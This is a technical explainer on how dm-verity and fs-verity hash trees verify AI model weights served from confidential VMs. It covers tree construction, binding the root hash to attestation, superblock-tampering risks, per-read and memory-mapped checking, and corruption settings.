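# Serving Model Weights from dm-verity and fs-verity Protected Volumes

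## Why weights loaded after boot need a root hash

dm-verity and fs-verity are features of the Linux kernel that check data for alterations each time the kernel reads it from storage. dm-verity protects a whole read-only disk or disk image, and fs-verity protects single files. Both rely on a tree of hashes. The value at the top of the tree, the root hash, is a few dozen bytes long and changes if any protected byte changes.

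Laptop and phone makers adopted these features to protect operating systems from tampering. A newer use is checking the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A large model's weights fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes. A customer who sends text to someone else's server normally cannot tell which weights produce the answer. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to openly published models, uses dm-verity to let its customers check.

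### Hashes and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output called a hash, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Someone who has a trusted hash of a file can therefore check a copy from an untrusted source by hashing the copy and comparing the two hashes.

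The trouble with one hash over a large file is that checking any part of it means reading all of it. A hash tree (Merkle tree) removes that requirement. Take a file of four blocks, A, B, C and D. Whoever builds the tree hashes each block to get a, b, c and d, then hashes these values in pairs, and then hashes the two results together (H is the hash function, and ‖ means joined end to end):

p = H(a ‖ b),  q = H(c ‖ d),  r = H(p ‖ q)

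The root hash is r. To read and verify only block C, a reader who holds r fetches C from the disk along with two stored hashes, d and p. Hashing C gives c, hashing c with d gives q, and hashing p with q should give r. If somebody has changed C, the result will not match r. An attacker who also changes d or p would still need to find a different input that hashes to the same value. The tree can therefore sit on the same untrustworthy disk as the data, and only r needs protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page says of the root hash that "there is no other authenticity beyond this point".

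In Tinfoil's example, the weights are 140 GB and the root hash is 32 bytes. Real trees usually have 128 hashes under each parent, so they are much flatter than the toy tree, and the path from a block to the root stays short even at that size.

Android phones use both methods. Android's *Use Verified Boot* explains that the phone loads small partitions into memory whole and hashes them once. The phone uses a hash tree for partitions too large to fit in memory, checking the data as it arrives. Model weights belong with the large partitions.

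### Disks, files and the page cache

Linux treats a disk as a block device, which is a numbered sequence of fixed-size blocks. A filesystem on top of it adds named files and folders, and records which blocks hold each file. When a program reads part of a file, the filesystem works out the block numbers and the block device returns the contents. The kernel then keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, so that it can serve repeated reads without going back to the disk. It drops old copies when it needs the memory.

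dm-verity works below the filesystem. It belongs to the device mapper, which *Using KitKat verified boot* (2014) describes as a kernel framework for virtual block devices, used for disk encryption among other things. The filesystem reads from the virtual device, and dm-verity fetches each block from the real one and checks it before passing it on. fs-verity does its checking inside the filesystem, file by file. In both cases the check happens on the way into the page cache, and the program that asked for the data needs no changes. Tinfoil runs an unmodified copy of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.

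### What a confidential VM can prove

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer simulated in software on a physical one. Ordinarily, whoever runs the physical machine can read and change everything in the VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory and keeps out the host, meaning the physical machine and its operator. AMD and Intel sell processors with this feature, which they call SEV-SNP and TDX respectively. Security engineers use the broader term "trusted execution environment", or "enclave", for any such hardware-protected area.

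Keeping the host out does little for a remote customer who does not know what is running inside. So when a confidential VM starts, the processor records a hash of what it started with, called the launch measurement. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a system whose measurements cover the boot firmware, the kernel, the initrd (a small temporary filesystem that Linux uses early in startup) and the kernel command line (the settings passed to the kernel as text when it starts). The hardware then signs an attestation report containing the measurements.

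The customer's software checks that signature against a certificate from the processor's manufacturer and compares the measurements with the expected ones, called reference values. Tinfoil publishes its reference values in an append-only public log. It also publishes the source code so outsiders can rebuild the image. The report includes an encryption key generated inside the VM. The customer's software checks that its connection uses this key, which confirms that it is talking to the machine in the report rather than another machine that forwarded a genuine report.

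### A host that changes the disk

The host supplies a confidential VM's disk, and memory encryption does not protect its contents because they come from outside the protected memory. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, assumes an attacker with complete control over every machine, network and storage bucket outside the enclave. The attacker may be an intruder or an insider at the hosting company.

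A malicious host can defeat a hash check at startup by returning genuine blocks when the file is hashed and altered ones when it is loaded. For example, a server might hash a 140 GB weight file, find the expected value, and then launch the inference program, which opens the file again and loads it. The page cache holds only as much of the file as memory allows, so the second pass may read much of the data from disk again.

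Kernel developers considered this problem before anyone applied it to AI. The dm-verity page distinguishes offline tampering, which happens while the system is not using the disk, from online tampering, which happens while it is. It warns that checking each block only on its first read misses online tampering. Similarly, the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page says that malicious disk firmware cannot change a file unnoticed while the system runs, because fs-verity checks data again each time the kernel brings it into memory.

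A program can also close the gap by reading the weights from disk only once. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the loader reads the weight files into memory, checks their hashes, and builds the model from those same bytes. This works, but developers have to add it to each loader, whereas a check in the kernel covers any program that reads the disk.

With either approach, a host can still disrupt the service, for example by returning bad blocks that cause an outage. The root hash is meant to prevent the host from changing the model's answers undetected. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers confidential VMs for AI inference, also treats the operator as trusted for availability. Its list of threats the set-up does not protect against includes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and the like) and vulnerable inference code.

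### Binding later reads to an earlier measurement

The launch measurement covers the machine's state at launch, and the weights are usually loaded later. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows for weights inside the VM image, on separate storage, or fetched from another service after boot. Tinfoil reads them from a separate disk after boot, so the processor does not measure them. In Tinfoil's benchmarks, the weights range from 549 MB for Gemma 3 270M to 554 GB for Kimi K2.

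Because the weights are loaded after boot, the attestation report may not identify them. Suppose an operator starts two confidential VMs from the same image with the same settings, then attaches the genuine weights to one and a cheaper model to the other. If nothing in the measured settings identifies the weights, both VMs produce the same measurement, and a customer who checks everything correctly will accept either.

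The remedy is to measure the root hash of the expected weights and the code that enforces it at the start. Both are small, and together they constrain everything read afterwards. Someone computes the root hash from the weights and publishes it. The operator puts it into the VM's settings, which the launch measurement covers through the kernel command line. During startup, the measured boot code sets up dm-verity with that root hash. When the inference program later loads the model, the kernel checks each block it reads from the disk and returns an error instead of data if the block does not match.

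A root hash in the settings has no effect unless code checks the data against it. The root hash must also be measured, because otherwise the host could build a valid tree over any weights and supply the matching root hash at run time.

The report shows the customer that the machine can read data from that disk only if it matches the root hash. It does not show that the machine has loaded the weights, because the measurement was taken before the machine read them. For the customer, this restriction is nearly as good as proof of loading, provided that the measured software loads its model only from that disk.

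Tinfoil's *Model weights* page uses Google's Gemma 4 31B as its example. The model's 31 billion parameters take up about 62 GB at two bytes each. The root hash in the configuration file is 64 hexadecimal digits, starting with 0900ca6b.

### Who wants this

Customers worry that a provider could save money by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a quantized one (a copy with the weights stored at lower precision). In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a customer could detect this from outside. They trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their quantized versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Asking a model directly about its size or precision produced a correct answer less than 5% of the time.

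Statistical comparison of many outputs did better on larger models, but a provider can weaken it by substituting only some of the time. The provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, are stronger evidence, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not offer them. The study measures how easily a provider could cheat, not how many do. Tinfoil also mentions accidental misconfigurations that degrade quality without anyone noticing.

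Developers whose weights run on someone else's machines have to protect them from both theft and alteration. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the developer ships a VM image and encrypted weights to the operator, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. This protects against theft, but encryption does not always protect against alteration. Tinfoil's writable encrypted volumes, for example, protect their contents against modification but not against a host that puts back an older copy of the disk. A root hash identifies one exact version, so older weights would fail the check. It also gives users some assurance when the developer keeps the weights secret, because they can see that the root hash has not changed since they last checked, even though they cannot recompute it themselves.

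Auditors need to know that the model they tested is the model the public gets. *Attestable Audit* (2026) considers an open-source inference server with proprietary weights. The auditor runs a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model processes), and issues a certificate that ties the scores to the hash of the weight file. Later, the measured server hashes its loaded weights and includes the result in its attestation evidence, so a customer can match the running model to the certificate. A dm-verity root hash could fill the same role as the hash reported by the server program, and the kernel would reject any data that didn't match it.

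### Origins

dm-verity comes from ChromeOS, Google's laptop system. Its developers wanted to detect altered system files at startup, but Chromium OS's *Verified Boot* design document estimated that checking the whole system partition first would add at least five seconds to the boot time of a netbook, for a partition of only about 75 MB. They proposed checking each 4 KB block on demand instead, against a tree of hashes whose top value came from an already verified kernel or startup image. Netflix, which had been porting the code to consumer electronics, asked for its inclusion in the standard kernel, in a message from Wesley Miaw. It went in with Linux 3.4, for which Kergon (2012), in *device-mapper updates for 3.4*, submitted the code. According to Android's *Verified Boot* page, Android 4.4 adopted dm-verity, and from version 7.0 Android stopped compromised devices from booting, where earlier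 versions had only warned the user.

fs-verity followed because dm-verity cannot protect files that people install and update one at a time. Biggers (2018), in *fs-verity*, posted the first patches with Android application packages as the main example: large files of which a phone may read only a small part, so that hashing the whole file before each launch would waste time. The code was ready a year later, when Biggers (2019), in *fs-verity for 5.4*, asked Linus Torvalds to merge it and mentioned two Android projects that planned to use it.

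Confidential VMs inherited dm-verity as a way to protect their operating systems. The *verifying deployment* guide from the AI developer Cohere lists a read-only system disk under dm-verity among the things its attestation covers. Tinfoil noticed that weights resemble an operating system image in the ways that matter here. They are large, nobody writes to them while the model is running, and a small unnoticed change could do harm.

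## How dm-verity turns a disk image into one root hash

A program called veritysetup builds a hash tree over the disk image that holds the weights. It does this once, before the kernel can check anything, and can run on any machine that has a copy of the image. It treats the image as a sequence of bytes, without regard to the files inside it. The kernel only compares data with the existing tree.

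### Building the tree

With the usual settings, which are SHA-256, 4,096-byte blocks and version 1 of the format, the steps are these:

1. Split the image into data blocks of 4,096 bytes.
2. Put the salt in front of each data block and hash the two together. The salt is a fixed value, the same for every block in the volume.
3. Write the hashes one after another into hash blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so each hash block holds 128 of them. If the last hash block is not full, fill the remainder with zeros.
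4. Hash these hash blocks in the same way, salt first, and pack the results 128 to a block. Repeat until a level consists of a single hash block.
5. Hash that last block with the salt. The result is the root hash.

In symbols, with s for the salt, D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the data blocks, and T for the single hash block at the top:

first hash block = H(s ‖ D₀) ‖ H(s ‖ D₁) ‖ … ‖ H(s ‖ D₁₂₇)

root hash = H(s ‖ T)

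T, the top block of the hash tree, is 4,096 bytes long and is stored on the disk with the rest of the tree. The root hash is the 32-byte hash of T.

Because dm-verity hashes each block with a salt, two volumes with identical contents but different salts have different root hashes. Version 1 of the format puts the salt before the block, while the older version 0, which Chromium OS used, puts it after. According to the Linux kernel documentation, version 1 also pads each hash with zeros until its length is a power of two, while version 0 packs the hashes tightly and leaves the spare space at the end of the block. The two layouts are the same for SHA-256, whose 32-byte hashes need no padding.

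Each node in dm-verity's tree has up to 128 branches, rather than the two in the four-block toy example. Tinfoil's popular account first describes the real tree as binary, but later gives the correct figure. The wide tree suits disks because they deliver data in blocks, so fetching one hash takes about as long as fetching it with the 127 beside it. A binary tree over a large model would have about 24 levels, compared with four in dm-verity. It would also take about twice the space, because a binary tree has nearly as many inner nodes as leaves.

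### Levels and overhead

Let N be the number of data blocks and k the number of hashes in a hash block. Each level is k times smaller than the one below it, so the number of levels L is the smallest whole number for which kᴸ is at least N:

L = ⌈log N / log k⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Counting from the level nearest the data, the levels contain ⌈N/k⌉, ⌈N/k²⌉, ⌈N/k³⌉ hash blocks and so on. Without the rounding, the total for a large volume is close to

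N × (1/k + 1/k² + 1/k³ + …) = N / (k − 1)

For k = 128, the tree is therefore about 1/127 the size of the data, or 0.79%. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on three model packs (single files that hold an image and its tree) of very different sizes. The overhead depends more on the hash function than on the size of the model. SHA-512 produces 64-byte hashes, so only 64 fit in a block and the overhead doubles to 1/63.

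Three levels cover up to 128³ data blocks, or 8.6 GB, and four levels cover up to 1.1 TB. Most large open models fall between those limits, so their hash trees have four levels. A volume of one data block has no hash blocks, and its root hash is H(s ‖ D₀).

### The tree for Gemma 4 31B

Tinfoil's documentation identifies its pack of Gemma 4 31B by a string with three parts: the root hash, the number 62578683904, and an identifier for the volume. The number is the length of the image in bytes. Dividing by 4,096 gives exactly 15,277,999 data blocks, and repeated division by 128, rounding up each time, gives the tree:

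| Level | Hash blocks | Data under one full hash block | Hashes in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nearest the data) | 119,360 | 524 kB | 47 |
| 1 | 933 | 67 MB | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.6 GB | 37 |
| 3 (top) | 1 | 1.1 TB | 8 |

That makes 120,302 hash blocks, which take up 492,756,992 bytes (about 493 MB) and add 0.79% to a 62.6 GB image. More than 99% of the tree is in level 0. The three upper levels total under 4 MB, so they fit easily in memory.

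Building the tree takes 15,398,301 hash computations, one for each data block and one for each hash block. Changing one byte of the weights changes only five of these hashes, those of the data block that contains the byte and the four hash blocks above it. The last of the five is the root hash.

A block's number determines where its hash is stored. Dividing 1,000,000 by 128 gives 7,812 with remainder 64, so the hash of data block 1,000,000 is in slot 64 of hash block 7,812 in level 0 (both counts start from zero). Dividing 7,812 by 128 gives slot 4 of hash block 61 in level 1, and so on up to T. An attacker therefore cannot swap two genuine blocks undetected, because each would be checked against the other's hash.

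### What the kernel needs besides the root hash

The kernel cannot work out any of this from the root hash alone. To set up a dm-verity volume, it takes ten arguments, which for the Gemma pack have these values:

| Argument | Value for the Gemma pack |
|---|---|
| Format version | 1 |
| Data device | the device that holds the pack |
| Hash device | the same device |
| Data block size | 4,096 bytes |
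| Hash block size | 4,096 bytes |
| Number of data blocks | 15,277,999 |
| Start of the tree, counted in hash blocks | 15,278,000 |
| Hash algorithm | sha256 |
| Root hash | 0900ca6b… |
| Salt | the SHA-256 hash of the model's name and revision |

The number of data blocks marks the end of the volume. Patocka's *dm verity target*, the kernel's code for dm-verity, also uses it to calculate the number of levels and then the position of each level on the disk. The levels are stored from the top down, so in the Gemma pack T is block 15,278,000, the eight blocks of level 2 follow it, and level 0 comes last.

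The right root hash does not guarantee that the other settings are right. A wrong setting often causes a mismatch, but Gemma's root hash, for example, fits both the 62.6 GB model and a 4,096-byte volume of hashes. Suppose someone gives the kernel Gemma's root hash and salt but sets the number of data blocks to one. The tree then has no levels, so the kernel compares the salted hash of the only data block directly with the root hash. If that block is a copy of T, the comparison succeeds, because veritysetup computed the root hash as H(s ‖ T).

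The trick works at every level of the hash tree because dm-verity hashes data blocks and hash blocks the same way, with nothing in the input to tell them apart. A volume passes verification if its data blocks are copies of the 8 blocks in level 2, the 933 blocks in level 1, or the 119,360 blocks in level 0.

The root hash also doesn't determine the format version. In version 1, the input to the final hash is the 32-byte salt followed by the 4,096 bytes of T. Version 0 puts the salt after the block, so someone could treat the first 4,096 of those same 4,128 bytes as a data block and the last 32 as the salt. The result is a valid one-block version 0 volume with a different salt and the same root hash.

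In the fs-verity documentation, Biggers notes that a root hash alone does not distinguish a large file from a small file that is a copy of its top hash block. fs-verity avoids this ambiguity by hashing the file's size and the hashing parameters together with the root hash. dm-verity has no such final step, so whoever opens the volume has to supply the correct settings.

### The superblock as untrusted input

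By default, veritysetup writes a 512-byte header, called the superblock, just before the hash tree. The superblock records the format version, algorithm, block sizes, number of data blocks and salt. veritysetup reads these settings from the disk when it opens the volume, so the user needs to supply only the root hash and the superblock's location.

Red Hat's *verity.c*, the part of the program that reads the superblock, checks that the superblock is well formed: it must start with the word "verity" and have a supported version, a known algorithm, and a salt of at most 256 bytes. Block sizes must be powers of two between 512 bytes and 512 KiB, a range set in Debian's *verity.h*. None of these checks shows who wrote the superblock. The program then passes the values to the kernel, which never reads the superblock itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the user-space tool is responsible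 for verifying the superblock's integrity.

On a confidential VM, the host supplies the disk, so it can write any values in the superblock. Most false values only make reads fail, and the host can cause an outage anyway, but a few deserve more attention.

If the host understates the number of data blocks, it can cut off the end of the volume and move the hash tree to match. As long as the tree keeps the same number of levels, every remaining block still passes verification, and the VM gets a shortened disk under the correct root hash. The filesystem records its own size, so the VM will probably detect the mismatch when it mounts the filesystem or reads a missing part. With a much smaller count, the host can present hash blocks as data, as in the one-block example. Those blocks contain only hashes and zeros that the host can't control, so they are very unlikely to form a filesystem that Linux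 will mount.

Overstating the number of data blocks is more serious than understating it. A slightly inflated count doesn't help an attacker, because the spare slots in the tree hold zeros and nobody knows how to find a block whose hash is all zeros. But a count above 128⁴ adds a fifth level to the Gemma tree, and the kernel then treats the genuine data blocks as hash blocks, reading every 32 bytes as the hash of another block.

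With ordinary weights the attack fails here too, because the attacker would have to find blocks that match hashes nobody chose. It could succeed if the attacker helped make the image and planted the hashes of other blocks inside it. An inspector who opened the volume normally would see the harmless contents, but the host could later change one number in the superblock and have the VM read the hidden contents under the same root hash. The attacker would need to control the start of the image, because the first 32 bytes of the genuine volume have to match the first block of the hidden one. If a standard packing tool lays out the image, the attacker has little opportunity to do that.

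The host could name a weak hash function and try to construct different data that matches the root hash. The kernel rejects a root hash whose length differs from the function's output, so a 32-byte root hash rules out functions with shorter outputs, such as MD5 and SHA-1. The host would need a function with a 32-byte output for which it could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, and no standard function of that length is known to be that weak.

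The program that parses the superblock runs inside the VM with high privileges, before dm-verity has checked any blocks. If the parser has a bug, the host could use a malformed superblock to break into the VM without attacking the hash tree.

Attacks on disk encryption show that the general worry is realistic. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports flaws in eight confidential computing systems that used LUKS2, a Linux encryption format whose disk header names the cipher. An attacker with access to the disk could alter the header so that the VM used a null cipher, which left its secrets readable. The projects fixed the flaws before publication. GitLab's bug report *Unsigned header allows attacker to choose vulnerable AES implementation* describes an earlier kind of header attack, in which the host selects a software version of the AES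 cipher that can leak information through the processor's cache.

dm-verity starts from a better position than LUKS2, because the root hash comes from outside the disk and the superblock has no field that turns checking off. An option to log bad blocks and return them anyway does exist, but whoever opens the volume has to ask for it. Still, the arguments above for why a false superblock does little harm depend on the filesystem, on who built the image and on the quality of a parser. It is simpler not to read the superblock at all.

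### How Modelwrap avoids the superblock

veritysetup has an option for this, `--no-superblock`, with which the caller supplies every setting. The question is then where the caller gets them. Modelwrap, Tinfoil's open-source packing tool, has taken them all from trusted sources since version 0.2.1, which came out on July 17, 2026. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) divides them into three groups:

- The format version, the algorithm and both block sizes are constants in the code. Every pack uses the same values, so there is nothing to look up.
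- The number of data blocks and the start of the tree follow from the image length in the pack's identifying string. For Gemma, 62,578,683,904 ÷ 4,096 gives the 15,277,999 data blocks, and the tree starts one block after the end of the data.
- The salt is the SHA-256 hash of the model's name and revision, for example google/gemma-4-31B-it followed by an @ sign and the commit number. The VM computes it afresh from the name and revision in its own settings.

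The code that opens the pack is part of the measured VM, and the attestation also covers the root hash, the image length and the model's name and revision. The host therefore cannot change any of the ten arguments that affect the result of the check without changing the attestation the customer sees. It can still choose which device to attach, but the blocks on that device have to match the root hash.

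The packing tool still writes a superblock, which the opening code skips, so there is a one-block gap between the data and the tree. Tinfoil's version 0.2.0, released five weeks earlier, already used a fixed algorithm and fixed block sizes when making a pack, but it did not yet have the functions that derive the salt and the tree's position when opening one.

Deriving the salt from the revision also makes it harder to plant hashes in the weights, as in the attack with the extra level. An attacker would need the salt to compute those hashes. But the salt is derived from a Hugging Face revision, which is a commit hash that depends on the repository's contents, including the finished weights. The attacker would therefore have to know the commit hash before producing the weights that determine it.

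The image length therefore needs the same protection from tampering as the root hash. If an operator measured the root hash but let the host supply the length at run time, the host could again choose the number of data blocks, which would bring back the ambiguities. The three-part string contains both values, and Tinfoil tells users to copy it exactly as generated.

U-Boot, a boot program common on small devices, takes a similar approach for operating system images. U-Boot's *FIT dm-verity Boot Parameters* describes a build tool that runs veritysetup without a superblock and stores the resulting settings in the boot image's metadata. A signature covers the root hash and the salt there. At startup, U-Boot turns the metadata into kernel settings. Since there is no superblock, the tree begins immediately after the data, one block earlier than in a Modelwrap pack. Using that starting position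 for a Modelwrap pack would point the kernel at the superblock instead of T, and every read would fail.

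## How each read is checked, including memory-mapped reads

After the VM opens a model pack, Linux presents it as a read-only virtual disk, and the VM mounts the filesystem on that disk. dm-verity checks each part of the pack when the inference server reads it, so the VM can open the pack without reading all the weights.

### One read from request to answer

Suppose the server asks for part of a weight file with read(), the ordinary system call for reading files. The request then goes through these steps:

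1. The kernel looks in the page cache. If the data is there, the kernel copies it to the server, and dm-verity plays no part.
2. If the data is missing, the filesystem works out which blocks hold it and sends a request to the virtual disk. The request usually covers many blocks, because the kernel reads ahead.
3. dm-verity passes the request on to the real disk and starts fetching the hash blocks it expects to need.
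4. When the data arrives, a kernel worker thread looks up the expected hash of each data block, hashes the block and compares the two.
5. If every block matches, the kernel marks the pages as valid and copies the data to the server. No program can read them from the page cache before that.

The filesystem's records, such as file names and block positions, come from the same virtual disk and go through the same check, so the host cannot make a file name point to different blocks.

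Step 4 needs more than one comparison because the hash blocks come from the same untrusted disk as the data. Patocka's code keeps hash blocks in a separate cache and flags each one that has passed a check. For each data block, dm-verity first looks at the hash block directly above it, in level 0. If that block is flagged, dm-verity takes the expected hash from it without checking the hash blocks above. Otherwise, it starts at the root hash and works down, hashing each block on the path that isn't yet flagged.

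For data block 1,000,000 of the Gemma pack, with no hash blocks in memory, the sequence is:

| Block to hash | Position on the disk, in blocks | Value it must match |
|---|---|---|
| T, the top block | 15,278,000 | the root hash |
| Level 2, block 0 | 15,278,001 | slot 0 of T |
| Level 1, block 61 | 15,278,070 | slot 61 of the level 2 block |
| Level 0, block 7,812 | 15,286,754 | slot 4 of the level 1 block |
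| Data block 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | slot 64 of the level 0 block |

A fully cold read of 4,096 bytes therefore requires computing five hashes. The next data block requires only one, because its expected hash is in slot 65 of a level 0 block that the kernel has already verified.

Tinfoil describes dm-verity as walking up the tree to the root on each read, but dm-verity works down the tree. According to the Linux kernel's *fsverity.rst*, fs-verity climbs the tree only until it reaches a hash block that has already been checked. dm-verity's downward route gives the same assurance, because every block on the path has passed a check, either during this read or earlier.

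Reading the whole Gemma pack from start to finish, with enough memory to keep the hash blocks in use, gives these counts:

| Hashes needed | Number of data blocks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,158,639 |
| 2 | 118,427 |
| 3 | 925 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 |

So for 127 of every 128 data blocks, dm-verity hashes only the data block itself. The total is 15,398,301 hashes, the same number it took to build the tree. Checking the full path for every block would take about 76 million.

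Scattered reads require more hashing than sequential ones. If the three upper levels are in memory, a read from a new part of the file usually takes two hashes, one for the data block and one for its level 0 block. By default, dm-verity fetches level 0 blocks in groups of 64, which cover about 34 MB of weights. That suits a server loading a file in order, but a program that reads a single 4 KB block may also trigger a 262 KB read of hashes, most of them unneeded.

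### When a block does not match

If a data block has the wrong hash, dm-verity rereads it from disk into a kernel buffer and hashes the new copy. If this copy matches, the read succeeds and the kernel logs nothing. A host that supplies a bad block first and the genuine block second gains nothing, because the server receives only the genuine one.

If the second copy is also wrong, dm-verity tries to repair the block, provided the volume includes error-correction data. The repaired block must also match its hash. If dm-verity can't repair the block, it logs the block's number, changes the volume's status from V (valid) to C (corruption), and fails the whole request with an input/output error, even if the other blocks in the request are good.

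A bad hash block does more damage than a bad data block, because the blocks beneath it can't pass verification until it does. A bad hash block in level 0 can make up to 524 kB of weights fail verification. If T is bad and no good copy of it is in memory, the whole model fails.

A program that called read() receives the error code EIO, so it can report the problem and exit. In Tinfoil's example configuration, the inference container restarts whenever it stops. With that setting, a block that stays bad would make the server fail and restart repeatedly.

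A bad block on the disk does not always produce an error immediately. In 2013, a user asked on the device-mapper mailing list why a full check of a volume found corruption while some reads gave no error. Patocka replied that the data might be coming from the cache, and suggested a direct read, which goes to the disk. This behavior is harmless for model weights because the cached copy passed its check when it was read from the disk, and the host cannot reach it in a confidential VM's memory.

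### Weight files mapped into memory

Many programs load weights without calling read() on them. A file in the safetensors format, which is common on Hugging Face, begins with an index listing the position and shape of each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's weights), followed by the raw numbers. GGUF, the format that the program llama.cpp uses to run models on ordinary processors, also stores raw tensor data after a descriptive header.

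The numbers need no unpacking, so a program can map the file, which means asking the kernel to make it appear as a range of memory addresses. Loaders for both formats commonly do this.

Mapping a file does not load it. When the program first touches an address in the range, the processor finds no memory assigned to that address and raises a page fault, which hands control to the kernel. The kernel looks for the page in the page cache and, if it is missing, reads it from the virtual disk with the same hash checks as before. The kernel then connects the page to the address, and the processor repeats the interrupted instruction, so the only effect on the program is a delay.

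A check built into the read() call would miss memory-mapped reads, which do not use that call. The Linux kernel document gives this as the reason fs-verity checks data as it enters the page cache. dm-verity covers both ways of reading for the same reason.

Calls to read() and memory-mapped reads fail differently when a block doesn't pass verification. read() can return an error code. In a memory-mapped read, the page fault occurs during a load instruction, which can't return an error. The kernel won't supply unverified data, so it sends the process a SIGBUS (bus error) signal, which kills the process unless the program has installed a handler for it.

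The server may crash while loading a model without printing any message. The cause is in the kernel log, where dm-verity records the bad block's number.

### Servers that read once and servers that keep the file mapped

Mapped pages are part of the page cache, so the kernel can drop them when memory runs short. The next time the program accesses a dropped page, it triggers another page fault, and the kernel reads the page from disk and checks it again, in case the host has changed the disk in the meantime.

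How often this happens depends on the kind of server. A GPU server reads the weights at startup and copies them into the GPU's own memory. Tinfoil notes that dm-verity is then no longer involved and the model runs at full speed. The kernel can drop the cached pages without affecting the server, which needs the disk again only when it restarts. After the copy, the integrity of the weights depends on the protection of GPU memory.

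On a CPU server, the mapped file may be the only copy of the weights in use. Suppose a 62.6 GB model uses every weight for each token (word or word fragment) it generates, and the VM can keep only 48 GB of the file in memory. For each token, the VM must then read at least 14.6 GB from disk, and dm-verity must check about 3.6 million blocks. This would be very slow even without the checks, so an operator would normally provide enough memory for the whole model. The program can also ask the kernel to lock the pages in memory.

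A GPU server usually hits a bad block while loading the weights, before it has answered any requests. A CPU server can run for days and then crash in the middle of a response, when a page that the kernel evicted under memory pressure is read back altered.

### Direct reads and transfers to the GPU

Some programs load large files with direct reads, which put data from the disk into the program's own buffer and leave no copy in the page cache. Direct reads of a dm-verity volume still go through the virtual disk, so dm-verity checks them. It checks them every time, in fact, since no verified copy of the data stays behind in the kernel. The hash blocks do stay in their own cache, so a program reading in order still needs only one hash for most blocks. (fs-verity turns direct reads into ordinary ones.)

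Direct reads are also the reason dm-verity reads a block again after a mismatch. During a direct read, dm-verity hashes the data in the program's memory, where the program can overwrite it. Patocka gives the example of a program that reads several blocks into the same buffer at once. The blocks overwrite each other, the hashes fail, and dm-verity used to report an error even though the data on disk was correct. Now it rereads the block into a kernel buffer, which the program cannot modify, and copies the data out only if the hash matches. The program can still alter its own copy later.

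Some transfer systems, such as NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, let a disk write into GPU memory without first putting the data in main memory. dm-verity can't check these transfers because it hashes data on the main processor, which needs a copy it can read. A loader that uses them has to bypass dm-verity and needs its own check, such as hashing the weights after they arrive. If the transfer software falls back to ordinary reads of the virtual disk, dm-verity checks those reads as usual.

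| How the data travels | Does dm-verity check it? | Result of a bad block |
|---|---|---|
| read() through the page cache | Yes, whenever it comes from the disk | Error code |
| Memory-mapped file | Yes, whenever it comes from the disk | Bus error |
| Direct read of the virtual disk or a file on it | Yes, every time | Error code |
| Disk straight to GPU memory | No | Altered weights reach the GPU |
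| Read of the underlying disk | No | Altered data reaches the program |

The underlying disk remains visible inside the VM as a separate device. If a startup script mounts this disk instead of the virtual dm-verity device, it gets the same files without any checks, and everything appears to work. The measured startup code therefore has to mount the dm-verity device.

### Copying out of memory shared with the host

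Disks normally use direct memory access (DMA) to write data into memory without involving the processor. This cannot work in the usual way in a confidential VM, because the host operates the virtual disk hardware and cannot access the VM's memory.

Linux solves the problem by using bounce buffers, as described in the Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb*. The VM sets aside unencrypted memory that it shares with the host. The host writes the disk data there, and the VM's processor copies it to the requested location in private memory.

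The VM has to copy each block into private memory before hashing it. If it hashed the block in the shared buffer first, the host could overwrite the block between the hash and the copy, and the altered weights would enter private memory unchecked. Hashing the private copy prevents this because later changes to the shared buffer don't affect it.

dm-verity follows the safe order without any special code for confidential VMs. It starts work only when the disk driver reports that the request is complete, by which time the kernel has copied the data out of the bounce buffer. It then hashes the data at the request's final destination. Hash blocks arrive by the same route, so the host cannot alter them after their check either.

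The extra copy takes time, and in May 2026 one kernel developer was investigating how to eliminate some of the copying under pKVM, a system for protected VMs on Arm processors. Gunthorpe (2026), in *dma*, objected that the kernel's DMA code should never decrypt memory that a driver passes to it: "You always have to bounce." If a future design let the host write directly to a request's destination, the VM would have to withdraw the host's access before hashing the data there.

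### Corruption settings

By default, a mismatch makes the read fail and the rest of the system keeps running. Whoever opens the volume can choose a different response by adding options after the ten arguments. The Linux kernel documentation lists these among others:

| Setting | Effect | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The read fails | The host can stop the server by damaging the disk |
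| ignore_corruption | The kernel logs the bad block and returns its contents | All protection against altered weights |
| restart_on_corruption | The VM restarts | One bad block interrupts everything in the VM |
| panic_on_corruption | The kernel panics, which stops the VM | The same, and the VM may stay down |
| check_at_most_once | dm-verity skips data blocks that have passed once | Protection against changes made while the VM runs |

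Under ignore_corruption, the log is a poor substitute for a check because a remote customer normally cannot see it and dm-verity stops adding entries after 100 errors. The attestation report does not change when dm-verity finds a bad block, so the customer would have no sign of the corruption.

The restart and panic settings make sense for a phone's operating system, where continuing with damaged system files could be dangerous. For a volume that holds only weights, they offer little benefit over failing the read. Restarting also risks a loop, since the VM will probably read the same bad block again. According to the documentation, software outside the kernel has to prevent such loops. Two similar options, restart_on_error and panic_on_error, apply when the disk fails to return any data.

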